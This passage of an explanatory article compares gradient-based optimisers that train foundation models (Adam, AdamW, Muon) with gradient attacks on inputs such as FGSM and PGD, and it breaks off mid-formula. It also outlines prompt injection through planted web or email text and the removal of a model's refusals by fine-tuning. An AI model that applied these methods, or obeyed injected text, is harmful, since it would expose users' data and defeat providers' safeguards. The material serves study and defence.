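# Gradient-based optimisation in training foundation models and in searching for adversarial prompts

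## Gradients with respect to weights and with respect to inputs

Gradient-based optimisation makes a number smaller or larger by repeatedly adjusting the quantities it depends on. The gradient is the list of the number's derivatives, one for each quantity, and it gives the direction and strength with which a small change in each quantity moves the number. When developers train a neural network, the number is a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a chosen target, and the quantities are the model's parameters, or weights. Attackers, and researchers simulating attacks, apply the same method to a trained model, but they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for an image or a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

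The models discussed here are mostly foundation models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines these as models that developers train on broad data by self-supervised learning and can then adapt to many tasks. In self-supervised learning, the correct answers come from the training data itself. For example, when a model predicts what comes next in a document, the correct answer is the text that follows.

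### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) gives a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, 32 layers and 6.7 billion parameters as typical sizes for a small academic model. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector of real numbers that has 4,096 entries in a model of that size. One can also write the lookup as multiplying a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's place and zeros elsewhere, by the table. The lookup takes far less computation, but the multiplication has a derivative with respect to the vector that represents the choice of token.

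The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer layers, each of which takes and returns one vector per token. Within a layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each position, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The final step is the unembedding, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes as a map from the vector for a token and its context to a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores to positive numbers that sum to one. To write text, the system samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

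The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Press explains that training sums this loss over every position in a passage, although generation needs only the prediction at the last one. A single run of the model on a thousand-token passage therefore yields about a thousand predictions to train on, and training would take a prohibitive amount of computation if each prediction needed its own run.

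### One backward pass, two gradients

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus in an order that avoids computing any derivative twice. The model first runs forward and produces a loss. Backpropagation then works through the layers in reverse, computing an error signal at each one, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output.

Take one layer that multiplies its input x, a row of numbers, by a weight matrix W to give z = xW, and write δ for the error signal ∂L/∂z. *Backward Lens* (2024), a study of gradients in language models, sets out the resulting weight gradient, an outer product of the layer's input and the error signal:

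∂L/∂W = xᵀδ

The chain rule gives a companion formula for the layer's input:

∂L/∂x = δWᵀ

Training needs both formulas. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's output as its input, and the second formula, δWᵀ, passes the error signal back to that previous layer. At the first layer, x is the input to the whole model, so applying the second formula there gives the input gradient.

*Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) points out that standard backpropagation does not use the gradient with respect to the input, although computing it takes only one more step back from the first hidden layer. Grosse and Ba make the same point in their university lecture *Optimizing the Input*.

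Training a language model already does most of the computation needed for the input gradient, because the embedding table is trained too. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the one-hot vectors of a prompt's tokens, E the embedding table, and G the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings XE. The weight gradient for the table is XᵀG. The input gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors is GEᵀ, which has one entry for every position in the prompt and every token in the vocabulary. Each entry estimates how the loss would change if a little more of that token were added at that position. Much of the difficulty of attacking text arises because a real prompt can contain only whole tokens.

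The two gradients take about the same amount of computation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, note that an input gradient requires a full forward and backward pass, much like a weight gradient, and that a single backward pass can compute both. When only the input gradient is needed, skipping the outer product xᵀδ at every layer saves some work. Bu (2022), in *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation*, found that this makes the backward pass twice as fast and the whole computation 1.5 times as fast. These figures fit Press's operation counts, in which a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two. Skipping the outer products reduces the backward pass to one unit and the total from three units to two, which is still a lot of computation on a large model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient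 Prediction* (2026) proposes to avoid the backward pass by fitting a linear model that predicts the input gradient from a hidden state computed in the forward pass.

### A worked example

A logistic model is about the smallest case in which both gradients appear. It has one layer and one output, the probability that the correct label is 1:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let the weights be (2, −1), the input (1, 1) and the correct label y = 1. Then z = 2 − 1 = 1 and p = 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. For this loss the derivative with respect to z is simply p − y, here −0.27, and the chain rule gives

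∂L/∂w = (p − y)x = (−0.27, −0.27)

∂L/∂x = (p − y)w = (−0.54, 0.27)

Both gradients contain the same error term. The weight gradient multiplies it by the input, and the input gradient multiplies it by the weights.

To lower the loss, a developer subtracts the weight gradient from the weights. With a step size of 1, the new weights are (2.27, −0.73). On the same input, z rises to 1.54, the probability of the correct label rises from 0.73 to 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.19.

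An attacker uses the original weights and changes the input to raise the loss. The input gradient is negative in the first coordinate and positive in the second, so the attacker lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5. The new input, (0.5, 1.5), gives z = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and p = 0.38. The loss triples to 0.97, and a model that outputs "1" whenever p exceeds 0.5 now outputs "0".

The step lowers z by 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5, the most that any change of at most 0.5 per coordinate can achieve against these weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the sign step finds the most damaging change exactly for any logistic model, but only approximately for a deep network. They trained a logistic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% when each pixel was moved by 0.25 on a scale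 from 0 to 1.

The developer here used the raw gradient and the attacker used only its signs, but either could have used the other's method.

### The two problems side by side

Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, notes from a lecture by Aleksander Mądry at MIT, write training and attack as a pair of optimisation problems. With θ for the weights and δ now for a change to the input, training looks for

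min over θ of the average of loss(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) over the training examples i

and the attack looks for

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

where Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.

| | Training | Attack on the input |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The weights | Pixels, or the tokens of a prompt |
| What is fixed | The training data | The weights |
| The loss | Averaged over many examples | Usually taken on one case |
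| Constraint on the solution | Little or none on any single weight | A small change to an image; whole tokens in a text |
| Access needed | Permission to change the weights | Control of the input, plus the weights to compute a gradient |

An attack can be written as a "min" as well as a "max". An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer, and attacks on language models usually take this form. In the logistic example the two are equivalent, because raising the loss for label 1 and lowering the loss for label 0 require the same signs.

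The averaging matters more. Belyaeva and colleagues argue that it is unsurprising when an ordinary trained model fails under attack, because the training problem contains no adversary. The goal is a low average loss on data drawn from some distribution, and a model can achieve that while failing badly on inputs that the distribution almost never produces, only one of which an attacker needs. This row of the table is not a strict rule, though, because an attacker can also average the loss over many images or prompts to find a single change that works on most of them.

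Images and text differ in the constraints they place on an attacker. A pixel value is close enough to a real number that an attacker can follow the gradient directly and measure how far the image has moved. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) identifies two problems with text. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and there is no gradient with respect to a discrete input. The one-hot formulation solves the second problem only formally, because the best point it finds may not correspond to any actual string. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They still judged gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on the text directly.

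### When the attack is on the weights

Attackers can change weights as well as inputs, although the table suggests that only developers change weights. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, and an attacker who can fine-tune the model can remove the refusals. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention. Despite its hostile purpose, it belongs entirely in the training column mathematically, because the attacker varies the weights, keeps the data fixed, and averages the loss over examples in which the model complies.

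An adversarial prompt works only while it is in the input and leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning alters the model itself. The altered model answers plainly worded requests it would previously have refused, so a filter that looks for strange prompts won't detect them. The attacker needs what Vassilev and colleagues call model control, the ability to modify the parameters. They name two ordinary ways to get it, openly published weights and public fine-tuning services. With published weights, the attacker changes a private copy, and other people's copies keep their refusals. With a fine-tuning service, the attacker supplies training examples and the provider's servers compute the weight gradient, so the attacker never sees the weights.

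People also optimise inputs for harmless or protective ends. Grosse and Ba list several examples, including generating an image that strongly activates one unit of a network to learn what the unit responds to. RPO, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, uses gradients to find prompt text that makes a model *less* likely to comply with harmful requests. Their own gradient-based attack got past it in 96% of cases.

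### Kinds of attack and levels of access

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. The term comes from work on image classifiers, where the error is a wrong label. With language models, researchers more often speak of jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, as Nasr and colleagues put it, the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, typically to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by planting text in a web page, an email or other material the model will read. The model then follows the planted text, for instance by sending private data to the attacker. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.

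Definitions of prompt injection vary. Vassilev and colleagues call injection through planted text *indirect* prompt injection, and they also recognise a direct kind, in which the user's own message overrides the application designer's instructions. Under their definitions, a single message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients with respect to inputs or parameters. The definition used by Vassilev and colleagues requires more, including knowledge of the training data, so an attacker who has the weights but not the data would count as "gray-box". The first definition suits gradient attacks better, because computing an input gradient requires the weights but not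 the training data. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access by this definition.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who receive the model's scores for each possible token from those who receive only the generated text. The scores are very useful because the attacker can use them to tell whether a small change to the prompt brought the model closer to the desired output, even when the generated text stayed the same. Neither kind of attacker can run backpropagation on the model, but both can search without gradients, or compute gradients on another model and hope the result also works on the target model.

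Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its stated goal under a stated rule. The rule may be mechanical, such as whether the output contains a fixed phrase, or it may require judging whether the model really complied. The rate also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tried. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that rely on careful wording or marking of the prompt. A fixed set of known injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers caution against comparing rates across the 12 defences in their study, because they used each defence's original evaluation and the benchmarks differ.

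## The optimisers that train foundation models

In the logistic example, the developer lowered the loss by subtracting the weight gradient from the weights. Developers of foundation models subtract a modified version of the gradient at every step. Their optimisers average gradients over time, rescale them weight by weight or, in the case of Muon, even out the strength of the gradient across directions. These modifications change the direction of the step as well as its length.

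### From gradient descent to AdamW

Plain gradient descent needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, which would mean running the model on trillions of tokens to take one step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a minibatch instead, a random sample of the data. With gₜ for the average gradient over the minibatch at step t, and η for the learning rate, the rule is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ

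The minibatch gradient is right on average but noisy. In the NVIDIA study *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) note that the gradient's variance is inversely proportional to the batch size if the examples are independent. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the typical error but takes four times the computation. They use this relationship to adjust the learning rate when they change the batch size. For a batch four times as large, they double the learning rate, which keeps the random part of each update about the same size.

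Momentum reduces the noise further by combining gradients from many steps:

bₜ = μbₜ₋₁ + gₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηbₜ

With μ = 0.9, a gradient that stays at 1 builds b up to 10, while a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 leaves b alternating between about +0.53 and −0.53. The weights therefore speed up in directions where successive gradients have the same sign and slow down where they have opposite signs. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025), a thesis on training algorithms, traces the idea to Polyak's "heavy ball" method of 1964. Nesterov's later variant computes the gradient at the point to which momentum is about to carry the weights.

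Adam adds a separate scale for every weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, describe it as the default optimiser for language models over the past decade. It keeps one moving average of the gradient and another of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

All these operations apply to each weight separately. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third line corrects for this. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient is steady moves by about η per step, whether that gradient is 3 or 0.003, so a single learning rate can work for weights whose gradients differ by a factor of a thousand. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less, because its average gradient is close to zero while its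 average squared gradient is not.

AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − η m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

The older way to shrink weights was to add a penalty on their squares to the loss. Adam then divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW applies the decay without dividing it by √v̂. According to Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, the main purpose of weight decay is to limit the scale of the weights.

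Developers also change the learning rate during training. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on open Portuguese language models, gives a typical "warmup-stable-decay" schedule. The rate rises for 2,000 steps, stays constant for 9,000, and falls for about 1,000. During the decay, the peak rate is multiplied by one minus the square root of the fraction of the decay completed, so the rate halves in the first quarter of the decay. The warmup keeps steps small while the weights are close to random and the optimiser's moving averages are based on only a few gradients. The decay reduces the effect of minibatch noise, which at a constant learning rate keeps the weights jittering around a low point of the loss instead of letting them settle.

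### Muon

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers, while Muon uses its matrix structure. Any gradient matrix G has a singular value decomposition, G = UΣVᵀ, in which the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values. Each singular value is the gradient's strength along one pair of input and output directions. A few singular values are usually much larger than the rest, so a plain gradient step changes the weight matrix mostly in those few directions.

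Muon sets all the singular values to 1. In the form with weight decay, its rule for a weight matrix W is

Bₜ = μBₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = UVᵀ, where Bₜ = UΣVᵀ

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)Wₜ − ηOₜ

*Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey of update rules, states that the purpose is to learn in rare directions as well as in the few dominant ones.

Computing a full decomposition for every matrix at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, describe a simple version. Divide the matrix by its overall size to get X, then repeat

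X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

The product XXᵀX has the same U and V as X, but with the singular values cubed. Each iteration therefore leaves the directions alone and replaces every singular value x by 1.5x − 0.5x³, which pushes any value between 0 and √3 towards 1. Small values grow by a factor of only 1.5 per iteration, however. Muon normally uses a faster polynomial, for which *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) lists the coefficients:

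x ← 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A matrix with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values of 0.999 and 0.033 after it is divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. After the usual five iterations, they are 0.70 and 1.13. The 30-to-1 imbalance is gone, but neither value is exactly 1, and the direction that was weaker is now stronger. The coefficients are chosen for speed over accuracy, and a singular value of exactly 1 would drop to 0.70 in a single iteration.

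### What developers use

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the model, citing faster convergence and better stability. It kept AdamW for the embedding table, the final prediction layer, the normalisation weights and a few small components. Its version of Muon runs eight of the fast iterations and then two with gentler coefficients (2, −1.5 and 0.5). The two gentler iterations bring values of 0.70 and 1.13 to within 0.001 of 1.

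DeepSeek also rescales Muon's step. Without this, the individual weights of a large matrix would move less than those of a small one, because the typical entry of an orthogonal factor with n rows and m columns has size 1/√max(n, m). Multiplying by √max(n, m) and a constant gives Muon's steps the same typical size as AdamW's, whatever the size of the matrix. DeepSeek could then reuse learning rates and decay settings tuned for AdamW.

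The Tucano 2 developers made a similar choice, using Muon for the attention and feed-forward weights and AdamW for embeddings and normalisation layers. They decided after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, in which the gradient's size fluctuated less from step to step with Muon than without it (0.077 against 0.191 on *Tucano 2 Cool*'s measure of volatility). This is modest evidence, because a steadier gradient doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Huang (2026), in *Muon as a Residual Connection*, names Kimi K2 as another large model that used Muon. These are all openly published models, so little can be inferred from them about what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use.

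In the NVIDIA study, which has the broadest comparison, Khona and colleagues tested AdamW, Muon and SOAP on models of up to 72 billion parameters. SOAP rotates the gradient into directions in which its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. The difference mattered most with very large batches, which developers want because they allow more chips to work in parallel. AdamW's results got worse with these batches, while the other two remained stable at up to 100 million tokens per batch. An improved version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon.

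AdamW still has practical advantages. It treats each weight separately, so developers can split its work across machines however they like. Muon stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two, but it needs whole matrices in one place. SOAP also needs whole matrices, and far more memory than either. The size of Muon's advantage is also less settled than its adoption suggests. Wang and colleagues put its speed-up over Adam at about two times, but *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) points to benchmarks in which the advantage shrinks once the older optimiser is properly tuned.

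### Steepest descent under a norm

The negative gradient is the direction of steepest descent only if the length of a step means its ordinary Euclidean length. Bernstein and Newhouse show that, without their moving averages, Adam and Muon's orthogonal factor follow from steepest descent under other measures of length, or norms.

Suppose a step Δ changes the loss by about g·Δ, and add a penalty that grows with the size of the step. The best step minimises

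g·Δ + (s/2)‖Δ‖²

where s sets how heavy the penalty is. Write Δ = −ct, with t a direction of norm 1 and c ≥ 0 the length. The expression becomes −c(g·t) + sc²/2. Whatever the length, the best direction t* is the one that makes g·t as large as possible. Call that largest value ‖g‖†, the dual norm of g. What remains is −c‖g‖† + sc²/2, which is smallest at c = ‖g‖†/s. The solution is therefore

Δ = −(‖g‖†/s) t*

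The norm decides the direction, and s affects only the length.

Under the Euclidean norm, g·t is largest when t points the same way as g. The step is then −g/s, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/s. The infinity norm measures a step by its largest entry alone. Once one entry has moved by 1, all the others can move by up to 1 without making the step any longer, so the best direction moves every entry by the full amount and t* = sign(g). The dual norm in this case is the sum of the absolute values of g. For the gradient (3, −0.5, 0.1) with s = 1, the two norms give:

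| | Euclidean norm | Infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction t* | (0.986, −0.164, 0.033) | (1, −1, 1) |
| Dual norm of g | 3.04 | 3.6 |
| Step Δ | (−3, 0.5, −0.1) | (−3.6, 3.6, −3.6) |

The Euclidean step moves the first weight 30 times as far as the third, while the infinity-norm step moves both the same distance. The attacker in the logistic example also took an infinity-norm step, which is the basis of the fast gradient sign method on images.

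For a matrix, the natural counterpart is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value and measures the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying G entry by entry with a candidate direction T and adding the results gives the sum of σᵢ(uᵢᵀTvᵢ), where σᵢ is a singular value of G and uᵢ and vᵢ are the matching columns of U and V. If T has spectral norm 1, no uᵢᵀTvᵢ can exceed 1. Setting T = UVᵀ makes them all equal to 1, so it is the best direction, and the dual norm is the sum of the singular values. For diag(3, 0.1), UVᵀ is the identity matrix and the dual norm is 3.1, so with s = 1 the step is −3.1 times the identity. Gradient descent would step by −diag(3, 0.1).

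In this example, taking the sign of each entry also gives the identity, so the infinity and spectral norms give the same update. They give different updates if the same two singular values lie along directions turned by 45 degrees. The gradient is then a matrix with 1.55 on the diagonal and 1.45 off it. Its sign matrix is all ones, which has singular values 2 and 0 and does not move the weights along the weak direction. The gradient's orthogonal factor is still the identity, which moves the weights equally along both directions. Shulgin, Laing and colleagues (2026), in *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update*, prove more generally that rotating a problem only rotates the path of the orthogonalised method but changes the path of sign descent.

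Setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 in Adam, and ignoring ε, leaves g/√g², which is sign(g), so Adam without its averages is sign descent. Even with the averages on, Adam's first step is a sign step, because the bias correction makes m̂ equal g and v̂ equal g². Setting μ = 0 in Muon leaves UVᵀ, the spectral case. Bernstein and Newhouse proved that Shampoo, an older optimiser, reduces to the same factor when its accumulated statistics are switched off.

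The derivation multiplies the direction by the dual norm, so steps should shrink as the gradient shrinks, but Adam and Muon have no such factor. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing the penalty with a hard limit, ‖Δ‖ ≤ η, removes the dual-norm factor. The step then has length η however small the gradient becomes, which makes a decaying learning rate even more necessary.

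Bernstein and Newhouse argue that a linear layer should have the spectral norm because the layer multiplies its input by W, and the spectral norm of a change to W limits how much the output can change. For a linear model with a squared loss, they prove that the new loss is at most its linear estimate plus a multiple of the squared spectral norm of the step, so the spectral step minimises an upper bound on the new loss. They argue that an embedding table should have a different norm because its inputs are one-hot vectors. This fits the practice of leaving embeddings out of Muon, although the norm they recommend for embeddings is not Adam's.

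### How well the account holds up

The derivation switches off the moving averages that real optimisers depend on. Suppose a weight's gradient is −1 on nine minibatches out of ten and +19 on the tenth. The average is +1, so the weight should go down, but sign descent on single minibatches would raise it nine times and lower it once. Averaging the gradients over enough minibatches gives the right direction. Bernstein and Newhouse say that averaging smooths out minibatch noise, but that its precise role is perhaps still an open problem.

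Crawshaw and colleagues include Adam's moving averages in the steepest-descent framework by letting the norm change at every step. Ignoring ε, Adam is then steepest descent under an infinity norm that weights each coordinate by √v̂/|m̂|. This is correct but explains little, because any step that moves each parameter against the sign of its momentum is steepest descent under a norm of this type with suitably chosen coordinate weights. The framework does, however, show that using Muon and AdamW together on different parts of a model amounts to steepest descent under one combined norm.

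Weight decay is missing as well. An exactly orthogonal Muon step adds at most η to the spectral norm of the weights, and decay removes a fraction ηλ of it, so a norm that starts below 1/λ can never exceed that value, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. Huang summarises work that interprets Muon with decay as optimisation restricted to weights within this limit, which is a different problem from descending the loss one step at a time. Xie and colleagues consider decay too weak to control the weights over long runs, because Muon limits each update but still lets the weights drift. Their alternative fixes the spectral norm of the weights and takes the steepest step under that constraint, with no decay on those matrices. It outperformed AdamW and Muon on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

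Even a complete steepest-descent account would not explain why the spectral norm should train language models faster than the infinity norm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, which has the same two lead authors as the later *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model with Muon on some matrices and Adam on the rest. The validation loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices, which decide which tokens attention reads, gave 3.89. Using it only for the value and output matrices, which carry the content, and for the feed-forward layers gave 3.59, about 94% of the full gain.

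A general argument about linear layers does not predict such an uneven result. The researchers propose that the matrices that benefit store facts as sums of separate pieces. Common facts dominate the gradient, and equalising the singular values lets the model learn rare facts too. In a classification test, Muon did about as well as Adam on frequent classes and better on rare ones.

Wang and colleagues (2026) measured curvature, which the linear estimate g·Δ ignores. If the gradient changes quickly along a step, the loss falls by less than this estimate. On a 124-million-parameter model, at equal validation loss, Adam's and Muon's steps had similar lengths and similar linear estimates of the loss reduction, but the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times as high. Muon's advantage on each step therefore came mostly from moving in flatter directions.

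Shulgin and colleagues work out when orthogonalising should help, using quadratic losses that they can solve exactly and giving each method its best possible step length. It helps when the gradient is spread over many singular directions and the strongest of them have high curvature. If all we know is a single curvature limit for all directions, the orthogonal step never guarantees more progress than the plain gradient step.

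They also found that exact orthogonalisation can be much slower than gradient descent when the remaining error has some tiny singular values, because it then takes full-sized steps in directions that need almost no correction. Muon's rough approximation helps because its five fast iterations can enlarge a singular value by a factor of at most about 485. A value of 0.00001 therefore reaches only about 0.005, and the step in that direction stays small. In the attention matrices of a transformer trained with Muon, they found that roughly one singular value in four fell in this range. The analysis leaves out momentum and noise, but it suggests that more accurate orthogonalisation is not always better.

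Shumaylov and colleagues dispute the norm account more directly. They built an optimiser called Kaon, which keeps the directions U and V but replaces the singular values with random numbers. Kaon closely matched Muon in training small GPT-2-type models. They also tested a family of updates, (GGᵀ)⁻ᶜG, in which c = 0 is gradient descent and c = ½ is Muon. The best settings for GPT-2 had c between ½ and 1, where the weakest directions of the gradient become the strongest in the update. They prove that steepest descent cannot produce this reversal under any norm that depends only on singular values. The five-iteration Muon step on diag(3, 0.1) turned 3 into 0.70 and 0.1 into 1.13, so by the same theorem it is not steepest descent under any such norm either.

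Reducing the largest singular values was necessary but not sufficient in these experiments. Plain SGD improved when the researchers removed the top 5% of singular values, but still fell short of Muon. They conclude that performance depends on how well the step agrees with the gradients of individual examples, how much descent is available along it, and whether the step size suits both. The experiments used small models, so they do not show that random singular values would work at DeepSeek's scale. Kaon also keeps the gradient's singular directions and caps the step size along each one, so its success is evidence against needing exactly equal singular values, but not against treating the gradient as a matrix.

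## Gradient attacks on images and other continuous inputs

Attacks on images use the same update rules as training, with pixels in place of weights, but they limit how far the input may move. For an image x with correct label y, the attack problem from the first section becomes

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here ε is the attacker's budget and is unrelated to the small constant in Adam. The changes that satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε form a norm ball, and the other condition keeps every pixel value valid. Under the infinity norm, each value may move by up to ε independently of the others. Under the Euclidean norm, a large change to one value leaves less room to change the rest. A common infinity-norm budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes an image altered by twice that much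 as visually indistinguishable from the original.

### L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the problem around and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label l. They minimised

c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, l), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

and searched over c for a value that gave the label l with little distortion. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which uses the differences between recent gradients to estimate curvature. They had also trained their handwritten-digit classifiers with L-BFGS, so the attack and the training shared an algorithm. On one small network, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 17 times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the classifier still got half of them right.

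The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues replaces this search with one step. With g for the input gradient,

x′ = x + ε sign(g)

This step is steepest ascent under the infinity norm, just as sign descent is steepest descent under that norm. It raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient g, which is the sum of the |gᵢ|. It is equivalent to one step of Adam with its averages switched off, taken in the direction that increases the loss.

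*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, to first order, an attacker can change a classifier's margin by at most ε times the dual norm of the margin's input gradient. A Euclidean budget gives the step εg/‖g‖₂, which is gradient ascent with a fixed step length. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best step puts the whole change into the one pixel value with the largest gradient.

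Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes to each pixel can raise the loss so much because an image has so many pixels. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the gradient has size 0.001 at each of them, a sign step of 8/255 raises the linear estimate of the loss by 4.7. The same step with random signs would typically change it by only 0.012, because most of the contributions would cancel.

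### Projected gradient descent

The linear estimate gets worse as the step gets longer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves the result to the nearest point in the ball. For the infinity norm, Π simply clips each value. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, a step that takes it to 0.54 ends at 0.53. PGD is sign descent, run uphill for many steps with a constraint, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack.

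Like a training run, PGD can stop at a local optimum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers compare this to the common belief that a network's training loss has many local minima of nearly equal value. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does.

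### Adam on the input

Clipping causes trouble for optimisers that remember earlier steps, because it moves the image to a point that the optimiser did not choose. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid it by writing the image as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid image and the optimiser can adjust w freely. It minimises

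‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

where Z are the logits, t is the label the attacker wants and κ is the margin by which t should win. With κ = 0, f falls to zero as soon as t has the highest logit, and the remaining steps go into shrinking the change.

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam. All three found equally good images, but Adam found them much faster, so they ran it for 10,000 iterations at each of 20 values of c. The choice of loss had a larger effect. The attack reached a randomly chosen label every time when they computed f from the logits, but only 44% of the time when they used the softmax probabilities. They were trying to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images.

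### Momentum and step-size schedules

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added the momentum rule from training to the iterated sign method:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one large gradient from dominating the running total. In training, momentum averages out minibatch noise, but the gradient on a single fixed image has no such noise. Dong and colleagues argue that momentum in an attack keeps the search out of poor local maxima specific to the attacked model. Their results fit this explanation. Against the image classifier Inception v3, the iterated attack already succeeded 100% of the time without momentum. When they fed the same adversarial images to a different classifier, Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%, compared with 28.2%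 for the single-step method. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) describes a later variant that uses Nesterov's form of momentum.

Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, adds a decaying step size. With sₜ for the sign of the gradient under an infinity-norm budget, its update is

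z = Π(xₜ + ηsₜ)

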